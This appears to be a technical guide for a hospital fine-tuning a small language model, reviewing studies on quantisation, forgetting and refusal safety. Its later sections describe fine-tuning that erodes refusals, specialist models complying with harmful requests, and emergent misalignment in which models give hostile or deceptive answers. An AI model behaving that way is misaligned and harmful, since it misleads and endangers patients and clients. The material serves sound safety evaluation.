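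| Model | MedQA: 16-bit | MedQA: 4-bit | MedQA: after QLoRA | MedMCQA: 16-bit | MedMCQA: 4-bit | MedMCQA: after QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.533 | 0.531 | 0.508 | 0.178 | 0.158 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.596 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.297 | 0.292 | 0.353 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.410 | 0.413 | 0.312 | 0.213 | 0.171 | 0.305 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.276 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.563 |
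| Med42-8B | 0.610 | 0.569 | 0.452 | 0.272 | 0.260 | 0.275 |

After rounding to 4 bits and training, Med42 scored about 16 points lower on MedQA than the 16-bit original. Rounding accounted for about 4 of those points and training for the other 12. BioMistral lost nothing on this test from rounding, but lost 10 points after training. The 4-bit storage may have made training less effective, but rounding alone does not explain these drops.

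It is odd that training on MedQA lowered scores on MedQA but raised them on MedMCQA. Twagirayezu and Mitra suggest that this trade-off is a general result of adapting 4-bit models to a narrow set of examples, but answer format is at least as likely an explanation. If the training answers had a different form from those the MedQA test expects, training could lower that score while helping models that had often got the form of MedMCQA answers wrong. Reading a sample of the wrong answers would help settle this.

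The result is still a warning for a hospital with 1,000 examples, because QLoRA did not reliably repair these 4-bit models, and testing on only one exam would have given the wrong impression of performance on the other.

### Larger models and other ways of rounding

The clinical study used GPTQ, so NF4 may not cause the same losses. Twagirayezu and Mitra describe an earlier evaluation by Zhan and colleagues (2025) that used NF4 on 12 models and eight biomedical datasets. It found little loss in recognizing medical terms, identifying relations between them, classifying text and answering questions. But it focused on models of 65 to 72 billion parameters, about nine times the size of the hospital's. The two evaluations also differ in tasks and rounding methods, so we can't conclude that size alone explains the different results.

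*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) found that the best 4-bit method depends on the model. The study compared three, AWQ, QUIK and QUIP#, on 1,067 questions designed to provoke unsafe replies. The table gives the percentage of replies that another language model judged safe.

| Model | 16-bit | AWQ | QUIK | QUIP# |
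|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 89.5 | 93.3 | 84.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.8 | 83.1 | 76.4 | 79.5 |

QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. According to Kaya's later review, an expanded version of the study covers 66 quantised variants of four models and again finds that no method is consistently the safest.

Kharinaev and colleagues also tested whether models could answer from supplied passages, which is closer to the hospital's task. Each prompt contained one relevant passage and two distracting ones. The share of Llama's replies that contained the correct answer fell from 68.4% to between 65.5% and 67.2%, depending on the 4-bit method. Mistral's share fell from 71.8% to 70.8% with AWQ but to 51.9% with QUIK, so the choice of method can greatly affect how well a model uses a document.

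*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses of safety with QLoRA. Before training, harmful requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B in 0.3% of attempts. After QLoRA training on ten harmless examples, they succeeded in 42.3% of attempts at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits. The training is a more likely cause than quantisation, because doubling the number of bits changed the result by only 0.6 percentage points. The paper, however, treats QLoRA as a quantisation method and presents the result as a danger of quantisation.

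In their test of rounding without training, harmful requests succeeded in 42.4% of attempts with AWQ at 4 bits, but the test used sampling settings that make refusals less reliable. Comparing that figure with the original 0.3% would greatly exaggerate the effect of rounding.

### Why the particular rounding errors matter

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (November 2026), Kaya tested two possible explanations for why studies of refusals disagree. The first is that any disturbance of a certain size pushes a given model in the same direction, and the second is that the result depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors.

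Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies and found two clear shifts in opposite directions. On 400 prompts designed to get around refusals, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% in 16 bits and 34.8% in 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a different test, in which the software wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and the model continued. A language model judged 18.0% of the replies harmful in 16 bits and 24.2% in 4 bits. Kaya's own labels suggest a larger rise, but with a wide margin of error.

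Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of these prompts, up from 9.5% to about 15%, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

To find the cause, Kaya calculated the rounding error *E* for every weight and built new models of the form

$$W' = W + aE$$

where *W* is the original weight. Setting *a* to 1 gives the 4-bit model's weights, and setting it to −1 reverses every error. Kaya also shuffled the errors within small groups of weights and replaced them with random noise of the same size.

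The shuffled and random errors shifted the models' behaviour in both directions, by as much as 7 points, but the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the real errors appeared to reverse each shift, although neither reversed result was statistically clear by itself. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to *a*. At half the real error, Llama's compliance rate was 5.8 points lower, but its next-token loss on ordinary replies had barely changed, so someone checking only the loss could easily miss a change like this.

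Among other 4-bit formats, AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M, a popular format for running models on personal computers, shifted neither. No 8-bit copy showed a significant shift after Kaya corrected for the number of tests, but 8-bit rounding still changed the judged outcome of 3% to 10% of individual replies in the test with a forced opening.

The experiment used only six random disturbances for each of the two models that shifted, and all three models were about half the size of the hospital's or smaller. The experiment also did not cover the software library that QLoRA normally uses. Kaya's results do not show whether an NF4 copy of the hospital's model will refuse more or less often, but they explain why a safety test of one 4-bit copy may not apply to another.

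### Choosing how to serve the hospital's model

If the hospital trains with QLoRA, the safest default is to serve the same 4-bit base model and keep the adapter separate. The base model then takes about 6 GB, and its weights match those used in training. The hospital should also serve the model with the same 4-bit settings and, if possible, the same software it used for training. Sandha and colleagues found that one mismatched operation between training and serving software could affect the loss more than their very small adapter did.

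If answers are too slow, the hospital can convert the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits, merge the adapter into them, and save the result at that precision. The merged model takes about 16 GB, which leaves roughly 8 GB on a 24 GB card. In a model with the layer sizes of Llama 3 8B, a 2,000-token summary needs about a quarter of a gigabyte of working memory, so several clinicians could use the model at once. Saving in 16 bits avoids the further loss of accuracy from rounding the weights again, but it does not recover any accuracy the base model lost in the first rounding to 4 bits.

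The evidence favours 8-bit storage over 4-bit where there is enough memory. An 8-bit base would take about 9 GB, which fits on the card for serving and probably for training too. The hospital should then train the adapter on the 8-bit base, because its rounding errors differ from those of the 4-bit base. If the hospital's summaries are short enough for 16-bit LoRA, it can train and serve in 16 bits and avoid the problem.

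The hospital should not round the merged weights to 4 bits again without testing the resulting model. Some merging tools round them automatically when they load the base model in 4 bits, so staff should check the format of the saved file. To test the merged model, they can run the 200 validation questions through it, the untuned model, and the trained model with its separate adapter. If the untuned model answers 140 correctly, the model with the separate adapter 174, and the merged model 142, merging has lost nearly all the improvement from fine-tuning.

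Even if the totals are similar, staff should read the answers that changed, especially those about doses, and repeat any tests of refusals before approving the merged model. They need to choose the serving format before they use the final 200 questions, so that the comparison tests the model clinicians will have.

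## Checking what the model has forgotten

To find out which other skills the model has lost, staff have to test it before and after training on work other than discharge questions and compare the results.

### Skills at risk

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they started from. Sixteen were public models trained on mathematics or programming. The team trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. Scores for general skills fell by 33.2 percentage points on average.

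| Skill | Trained for | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions about format and length | Programming | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Answering from a passage, or saying that it has no answer | Programming | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Answering a series of questions about a passage | Programming | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Reasoning about plans | Programming | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Replying in the language of the question | Nutrition | 77.3 | 1.9 |
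| Noticing that a message is not about food | Nutrition | 98.8 | 22.6 |

The nutrition models are the most similar to the hospital's because they also learned to give one kind of answer in one format. After training, one of them replied to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value.

Each of these skills matters on a ward. A pharmacist may ask for only the drugs the ward stopped, one per line, and get the standard full answer instead. A nurse may need a reply in Polish to show to a patient. Working out whether a 14-day supply of tablets will last until the clinic appointment takes some reasoning, even though the summary gives both dates.

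The public models were probably trained on far more examples than the hospital has, so these figures are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how much the hospital's model will forget.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports results from a training set closer in size to the hospital's. After Llama 3 8B Instruct was fine-tuned on LIMO, a set of about 800 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, its scores fell in all 14 subject groups of a general knowledge exam. They fell by 12.0% in engineering, but by only 3.7% in law, 1.1% in health and 0.4% in biology. If most of the hospital's training answers come from adult medical wards, its staff can't assume that performance in paediatrics and obstetrics will fall equally, or that a good average rules out a large drop in one of them.

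### Reading long documents

A discharge summary can run to several thousand tokens, and its most important line may be a late correction to the drug list. *Fine-Tuning Medical Language Models for Enhanced Long-Contextual Understanding and Domain Expertise* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of reading with open-book exams. Each prompt contained a question from a Chinese medical exam and the knowledge needed to answer it. The model had to answer from that text alone, giving only the correct option.

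Average scores ranged from 38% to 76% for five general models and from 5% to 35% for six medical models. HuatuoGPT-II scored lowest, despite having some of the best medical knowledge in the group. The team concluded that heavy medical fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to read long text and follow instructions.

This comparison is weak evidence about reading. The general models included GPT-4 and other large commercial systems, so they differed from the medical models in much more than medical training. HuatuoGPT-II's score of 5% on a multiple-choice exam also suggests that it often failed to answer in the required format. The paper does not report how long the supplied texts were.

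In a second, better-controlled experiment, Yang and colleagues trained four sizes of one general model, Qwen1.5, on different mixtures of general and medical question-and-answer pairs, then gave all the trained models the same open-book exams.

| Parameters | 90% general data | 50% general data | 10% general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 39.0 | 37.6 | 33.7 |
| 4 billion | 52.5 | 51.1 | 49.5 |
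| 7 billion | 63.0 | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| 14 billion | 68.8 | 68.1 | 64.9 |

Models trained mostly on general data scored 3 to 5 points higher than those trained mostly on medical data. With medical data alone, the 7-billion-parameter model scored between 51.7% and 58.7%, with no steady trend as the dataset grew from 10,000 pairs to 200,000. The paper gives no scores for the untuned Qwen models, so it is unclear whether the general data prevented a loss or produced a gain.

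The passage tests in Tang's study are better evidence that fine-tuning can damage reading, because they compare each model with its own starting point.

### The case that LoRA protects old skills

LoRA has a reputation for limiting forgetting, largely because of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They trained the version of Llama 2 7B without chat training on programming and on mathematics. In each field, they tried continued pre-training on up to 20 billion tokens and fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs (73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics). They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

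The table shows the results of fine-tuning on programming questions. Forgetting is measured by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning and school science.

| Method | Programs correct after 4 epochs | Old skills after 4 epochs | Old skills after 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.358 | 0.652 | 0.609 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.417 | 0.632 | 0.510 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.498 | 0.631 | 0.517 |
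| Full fine-tuning | 0.470 | 0.512 | 0.414 |

After four epochs, the rank-256 adapter had learned at least as much as full fine-tuning and scored 12 points higher on the old skills. The rank-16 adapter preserved the most but also learned the least. Weight decay and dropout, two standard precautions against overfitting, did not reduce forgetting in full fine-tuning.

LoRA had no such advantage in mathematics. After two epochs, the fully fine-tuned model solved 64.1% of school math problems and scored 0.599 on old skills. The model with a rank-256 adapter had the same old-skills score after four epochs but solved 62.5% of the problems. Training on a broad mixture of 326,000 instruction examples caused little forgetting with either method. Full fine-tuning scored slightly higher than LoRA on old skills after two epochs and had fallen behind by the sixth.

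### New directions in the weights

In the Brazilian guideline study, by contrast, LoRA caused more forgetting than full training. Abonizio and colleagues suggest an explanation from *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024), which examines how each method changes the weight matrices.

Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, in what is called its singular value decomposition:

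$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input, *v*ᵢ, and produces output in one direction, *u*ᵢ. The singular value σᵢ is the piece's strength, so the pieces with the largest singular values have the most influence on the layer's output.

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the output directions before and after training. After full fine-tuning, each of the ten strongest directions in a matrix still closely resembled an original one. After LoRA, some of the strongest were new. The paper calls these "intruder dimensions" and defines them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A direction *y* in the tuned matrix is an intruder if its similarity to every original direction *x*ᵢ is below a threshold ε:

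$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

A low-rank adapter has to fit its whole change to the weights into a few directions, which is probably why some of those directions become so strong. In Llama 2 7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to 256 but not at rank 2,048.

Models with more intruders forgot more. In RoBERTa, a small text classifier, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 across training runs with different learning rates. In Llama 2 7B it was 0.59. To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, the team weakened the strongest one in each matrix:

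$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{tuned}}+(\lambda-1)\,\sigma\,u v^{\top}$$

The factor λ scales the strength of the intruder, from 0, which removes it, to 1, which leaves it unchanged. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders caused part of the forgetting in these models.

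In the same paper, LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both methods did equally well on the new task. It forgot more at high learning rates and when the team trained on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each one. But the evidence on training tasks in sequence conflicts. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, another small model, on several tasks in turn. LoRA forgot 0.6% on average and full fine-tuning 19.9%, although LoRA's final accuracy was 5 points lower.

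Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, dispute the importance of new directions, meaning those with no close match in the original weights. They found that full training of the same layers also put most of its change into new directions. The share was 96% for ordinary LoRA and 97% for a modified version that forgot far less. Their measure counts weak directions as well as strong ones, so their result is compatible with the earlier finding. Forgetting may depend less on whether a direction is new than on how concentrated the change is in a few directions.

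### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the learning rate. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained Llama 2 7B on the same mathematics data as Biderman's team, using a range of learning rates. When they compared the methods only at the rate where each learned the most, they reproduced the earlier result that LoRA learns less and forgets less. But full fine-tuning forgot less at lower rates, and across the whole range it offered better combinations of learning and remembering than LoRA.

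In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trained four models of 1 billion parameters at different learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates scored lower on six general tests. Doubling the size of a training step roughly doubled the change in the model's internal representations but less than doubled the reduction in loss. A model trained in larger steps has therefore changed more by the time it reaches a given loss.

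LoRA can forget as much as full fine-tuning when the two methods learn equally well. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares them on MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. LoRA at rank 16 corrected 193 of the model's wrong answers, and full fine-tuning corrected 191. But LoRA also lost 286 answers that had been right before, and full fine-tuning lost 264, which in each case was about half of the model's original correct answers.

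Rank also affects forgetting, but the direction varies between studies. In Biderman's experiments, models trained at higher ranks forgot more because they learned more. Liu and colleagues generally found a better trade-off between learning and forgetting at higher ranks. In Shuttleworth's tests, keeping the scaling factor α fixed at 8 produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting than setting it to twice the rank. The hospital plans to use rank 16 with an α of 32, which follows the safer rule.

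The starting models also differed. Biderman's had no chat training to lose, while the Brazilian team started from a chat model, and its ability to follow instructions declined most. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the runs with one text generator, LoRA still lost an average of 4.7 points on the four tests that didn't measure instruction following, while full training lost 1.5. The Brazilian paper does not give the rank or learning rate of its LoRA runs, so poor settings remain a possible cause.

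The hospital therefore has little reason to rely on LoRA to prevent forgetting. Its 600 training answers contain about 48,000 tokens, less than a thousandth as many as the smallest dataset in Biderman's study, so its model may well forget less than any model in that study did. But nobody has shown this for QLoRA on a dataset this small, and high learning rates or many epochs could still damage the model.

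### Remedies and what they cost

**Mixing in general data.** Adding general examples to the training set, often called replay, continues to train the model on its old skills. In Yang's experiment, a mostly general mixture added 3 to 5 points on the open-book exams but left less room for medical examples. In the Brazilian study, replay brought little benefit, and the model learned less of the guidelines. Replay works less well after medical training is complete. When Yang and colleagues gave medical models a second round of training on general data, HuatuoGPT-II gained 13.5 points but another model lost 4.8.

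*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replay also let very small models trained on English learn Spanish at a high learning rate without the forgetting that such rates otherwise cause.

The hospital could supplement its 600 answers with 150 general requests, including some in other languages and some with unusual formatting rules. Training would take about 25% longer if the added examples are similar in length to the existing ones. No study cited here identifies the best proportion of general requests for such a small dataset.

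Lowering the learning rate requires only more training time, but it does not always reduce forgetting. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on worked reasoning. One epoch at a learning rate of 0.00005 lowered the model's instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3%. At 0.00001, the score fell to 40.5%, and a second epoch barely changed it. The model trained at the lower rate had learned less of the new task, so it may have been only partway through a change of style.

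*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proposes a schedule that takes small steps while the training loss is high and larger ones as it falls. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) tests a penalty on changes to weights that matter for older skills. This preserved about 4 points more of the old performance than ordinary LoRA did. Stronger penalties preserved more but made the model learn less, or more slowly.

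**Limiting the adapter's singular values.** Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, cap the adapter's singular values during training so that no one direction becomes too strong. They write the adapter in the same form as the decomposition above and base the cap on the original matrix's singular values.

They trained Llama 2 7B on commonsense questions and measured forgetting by perplexity on ordinary web text, where lower is better. Ordinary LoRA raised perplexity from 7.61 to 15.26. With the cap, perplexity rose only to 10.71, and accuracy on the new tasks was 81.0% instead of 77.6%. The benefit was smaller in the older LLaMA 7B, where perplexity rose from 7.58 to 10.54 without the cap and to 9.53 with it. The method adds very few weights and a little computation, but the hospital would need custom training code.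 Perplexity on web text is also weak evidence of whether a model still replies in Polish.

Sawada and Goyal train the adapter to spread its change to the weights evenly across the available directions. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 19.6 to 14.7 and slightly improved the fit to the training data. They used an adapter of rank 896, so the gain at rank 16 could be much smaller.

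If the hospital keeps the adapter separate, it can switch the adapter off and get the original 4-bit model back. Software can use the adapter for questions about discharge summaries and turn it off for everything else, which completely restores the old skills for those other requests. The requests then have to be sorted, either by staff choosing from a menu or by an automatic rule that will sometimes be wrong. If the hospital merges the adapter into the model, it loses this option unless it also keeps a copy of the base model.

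Sorting does not help when one request needs both old and new skills, such as a question in Polish about a discharge summary. Tang and colleagues handle such requests in two passes. The tuned model answers first, and then the base model reads the question and that answer and writes the final reply. Across their 19 pairs of models, this kept an average of 92% of the gain from fine-tuning and recovered 94% of the lost general skill. The nutrition models replied in the right language 73.7% of the time, up from 1.9%.

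The hospital could run both passes with one copy of the base model in memory, turning the adapter on for the first and off for the second. Staff would wait roughly twice as long for an answer. The base model could also change a correct dose to a wrong one, so the hospital would have to test the final replies as well as the first ones.

### Before-and-after checks

Staff can write about 50 prompts for each of the following checks and give them to the model with the adapter off and then on, keeping the other settings the same.

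- **Instructions:** requests with a rule that is easy to verify, such as "list only the stopped drugs, one per line".
- **Reasoning:** questions that combine two facts from a summary, such as a discharge date and a number of tablets.
- **Long summaries:** the same fact placed near the beginning, middle and end of a long document, and some old doses that a later line corrects.
- **Languages:** questions in the languages that staff and patients use, marked for both the content and the language of the reply.
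- **Specialties:** summaries from wards that supplied few or no training answers.
- **Unrelated messages:** greetings and questions about the staff rota, which should not produce a drug or a dose.

The 300 medical facts that the hospital set aside earlier cover the loss of factual knowledge.

For each check, staff should count the answers that changed in each direction. Suppose 12 of the 50 reasoning answers went from right to wrong and 3 went from wrong to right. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. With six checks, one such result could still be chance, so it makes sense to write 50 new prompts of the same kind and repeat the test before changing the training run.

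## Checking refusals and harmful advice

The checks so far don't cover requests that the model should refuse. Someone on a ward might ask how to alter a chart to hide a missed dose. Developers train chat models to decline such requests, but the hospital's 1,000 answers include no such refusals. A tuned model could keep its reading, reasoning and language skills but stop refusing harmful requests.

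### How harmless data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two instruction datasets with no harmful purpose. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions, based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of replies with the worst score.

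| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models may have forgotten some of their safety training. Being helpful can also conflict with avoiding harm, and ordinary instruction data mostly rewards doing what the user asks.

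Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened Llama's refusals more, but extra epochs did not necessarily weaken them further. The hospital plans a batch size of 8, smaller than any in that experiment. But the team trained all of Llama's weights, so the hospital cannot use the results to predict how much a LoRA adapter would weaken refusals.

### Refusal directions

At each layer, Llama 3.1 8B represents a token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Earlier research found that refusals depend on one or a few directions in this space. When a harmful request moves the vector along them, the model tends to refuse, and changing the vector along them can switch refusals on or off. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, describe the refusal region as a cone:

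$$\mathcal{C}=\Big\{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,b_j \;:\; \alpha_j\ge 0\Big\}$$

Each *b*ⱼ is a refusal direction and each αⱼ is its amount, so the cone contains every mixture of these directions with no negative amounts. Ordinary training doesn't protect these directions. An update that makes the answers to discharge questions more probable also changes the vectors for other prompts, and part of that change can be along the refusal directions.

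Asif and Amiri measured how much of the change caused by training lay along the refusal directions. Over 1,000 training steps, the size of that part relative to the whole change rose from 0.12 to 0.46. A random change would give about 0.03, because there are four refusal directions among 4,096 dimensions. By the end, harmful prompts also activated the refusal directions about a third less strongly. Attack success, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful reply, rose from 7% to 41%.

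These changes could have occurred together without one causing the other. The remedy provides better evidence, because it penalises movement along the refusal directions. In simplified form, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|P\,(\tilde h-h)\big\|^2$$

*h* is the model's original vector, *h̃* is the vector after training has edited it, and *P* keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the refusal directions. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 cut attack success from 41% to 12% and lowered the score on ordinary tasks only from 0.781 to 0.772. Since only the penalty changed, this is good evidence that movement along a few directions causes much of the damage.

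Asif and Amiri also trained Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA and on two non-medical datasets. All the training examples were harmless. The ranges in the table cover three sets of harmful prompts.

| Training data | Attack success: LoRA | Attack success: RefusalGuard | Task accuracy: LoRA | Task accuracy: RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 33–38% | 4–5% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| School mathematics | 34–39% | 4–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
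| General instructions | 35–40% | 5–6% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

The results don't include an attack success rate for the untuned model in these experiments, but the same model started at 7% in the 1,000-step run. If that is a fair baseline, LoRA training on medical exam questions raised the attack success rate about fivefold. Training on mathematics problems raised it just as much, so medical content is unlikely to be the cause.

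### Why another study found little harm

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) also used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics. They classed 6.9% of its replies to harmful requests as harmful, up from 5.1% before training. Asif and Amiri found 34% to 39% for the same model and kind of training data. The two studies used different harmful prompts, judges and training settings, and nobody has worked out which of these explains the gap.

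The mathematics run was part of a larger experiment in which the team trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA set-ups, for five epochs each. The team tested the models on 1,840 harmful requests and used Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content, as the main judge. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended close to where they had started. Qwen3-4B gave harmful replies to 27.0% of the requests before training and 8.5% after training on mathematics.

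The team doesn't know why refusals recovered. The hospital plans to train for at most three epochs and keep the version that does best on its validation questions. That version could come from the period when refusals are weakest, so the hospital needs to test the refusals of the exact version it keeps.

The conclusion also depended on the choice of test. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B became safer on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, harmful replies became rarer between the first and fifth epochs, even though the model complied with more of the requests. This is possible because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe general information and a warning.

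Broken answers can inflate a model's harmfulness score. After training on ARC, a dataset of school science questions with single-letter answers, the Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. The measured harmfulness of Qwen3-8B rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, but much of that increase is probably due to Llama Guard's misclassifications.

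An overfitted discharge model could fail in a similar way. The table shows four invented replies to the request about hiding a missed dose.

| Reply | Refusal? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help hide a missed dose. Please tell the nurse in charge." | Yes | No |
| An explanation of how staff correct a chart openly | No | No |
| "Apixaban 5 mg twice a day" | No | No, though an automatic judge might say yes |
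| Steps for altering the record unnoticed | No | Yes |

A test that counts refusals would mark the apixaban reply as a failure, while a careful reader checking for harmful help would mark it as a pass. Neither result shows whether the model still recognises a harmful request, because the reply does not address the request. If the request were worded differently, the model might give a fluent and harmful answer.

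Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the replies, since a high value can indicate broken text. They also suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the training task, which for the hospital means attaching a discharge summary to each request. If there are only a hundred or so replies, staff can read them all.

### Medical, legal and financial models

If training on medical data can weaken refusals, published medical models might be less safe than the general models they came from. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested this for 14 medical models. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 instructions to do something harmful, such as ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated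 the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

Seven of the 14 medical models had fewer violations than their general counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe with 4 billion parameters and safer with 27 billion. This suggests the effect depends on how each developer trained the model, so a hospital can't assume that a medical model is safer or more dangerous than a general one.

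The test may have missed some deterioration because many of the general models were already unsafe. Llama models committed violations in 80.7% of cases on average, so medical versions could not do much worse. Across all 72 models, the median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for commercial ones. Newer and larger open-weight models had lower rates. A hospital may therefore gain more safety by choosing a newer base model than by choosing between medical versions of an old one. But these rates are for robot commands and may not apply to written answers.

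In *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,635 harmful requests that would violate professional codes of conduct: 911 in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. They kept a request only if three experts in the field agreed that it was harmful. Two language models then scored replies from 19 models on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

Several specialised models, especially in law and finance, were among the least safe. When asked how to leak a client's information to the press without being caught, the legal model DISC-LawLLM suggested ways to stay anonymous. FS-LLaMA, a financial model, complied with a request to show clients only the profitable years.

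A law firm or bank could reuse these requests. However, the scores do not show that specialised training made the models unsafe, because Hui and colleagues did not compare each specialised model with its own base model. Some of those base models may have had little safety training to lose.

### Harm that nobody asked for

A model can also become harmful without any harmful request. In emergent misalignment, training on bad answers in one narrow field makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the original experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), which used 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code that didn't mention the security flaws. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers, including misogyny and a wish to destroy humanity, to unrelated open questions about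 20% of the time. An open-weight model with 32 billion parameters did so 4.7% of the time after training with a rank-32 adapter.

Turner and colleagues (2025) then produced the effect by training models on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Drake and Eberstadt used the medical set, which contains 7,049 harmful answers to health questions and a matching set of good answers. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B for one epoch and collected 800 replies to eight open questions. The model gave coherent but misaligned answers 22.1% of the time after training on the bad advice and 1.0% of the time after training on the good advice. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the bad advice gave such answers about 24% of the time, so the effect is not limited to models larger than the hospital's.

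Drake and Eberstadt also varied the adapter rank, though only with the insecure code. The table gives the results for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights | 0.3% |

Smaller adapters caused more misalignment, except in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, where the rate stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a general harmful character that the model already had. The hospital's model is closer in size to the 7B and 14B models. However, a low rank is not evidence that it is safe, because bad medical advice caused far more misalignment than insecure code when the team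 trained all the weights.

Several experiments support the idea that models learn a harmful character, or persona, in pre-training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that bad training data strengthened internal features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open-weight models. Artificially strengthening a single feature made a normal model misaligned in up to 62% of its answers, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned the models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

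The persona does not fully explain the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment in one trained model from 21% to 10% by removing the persona's direction from its internal activity. But when they steered a model away from that direction while training it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

### How many errors are too many?

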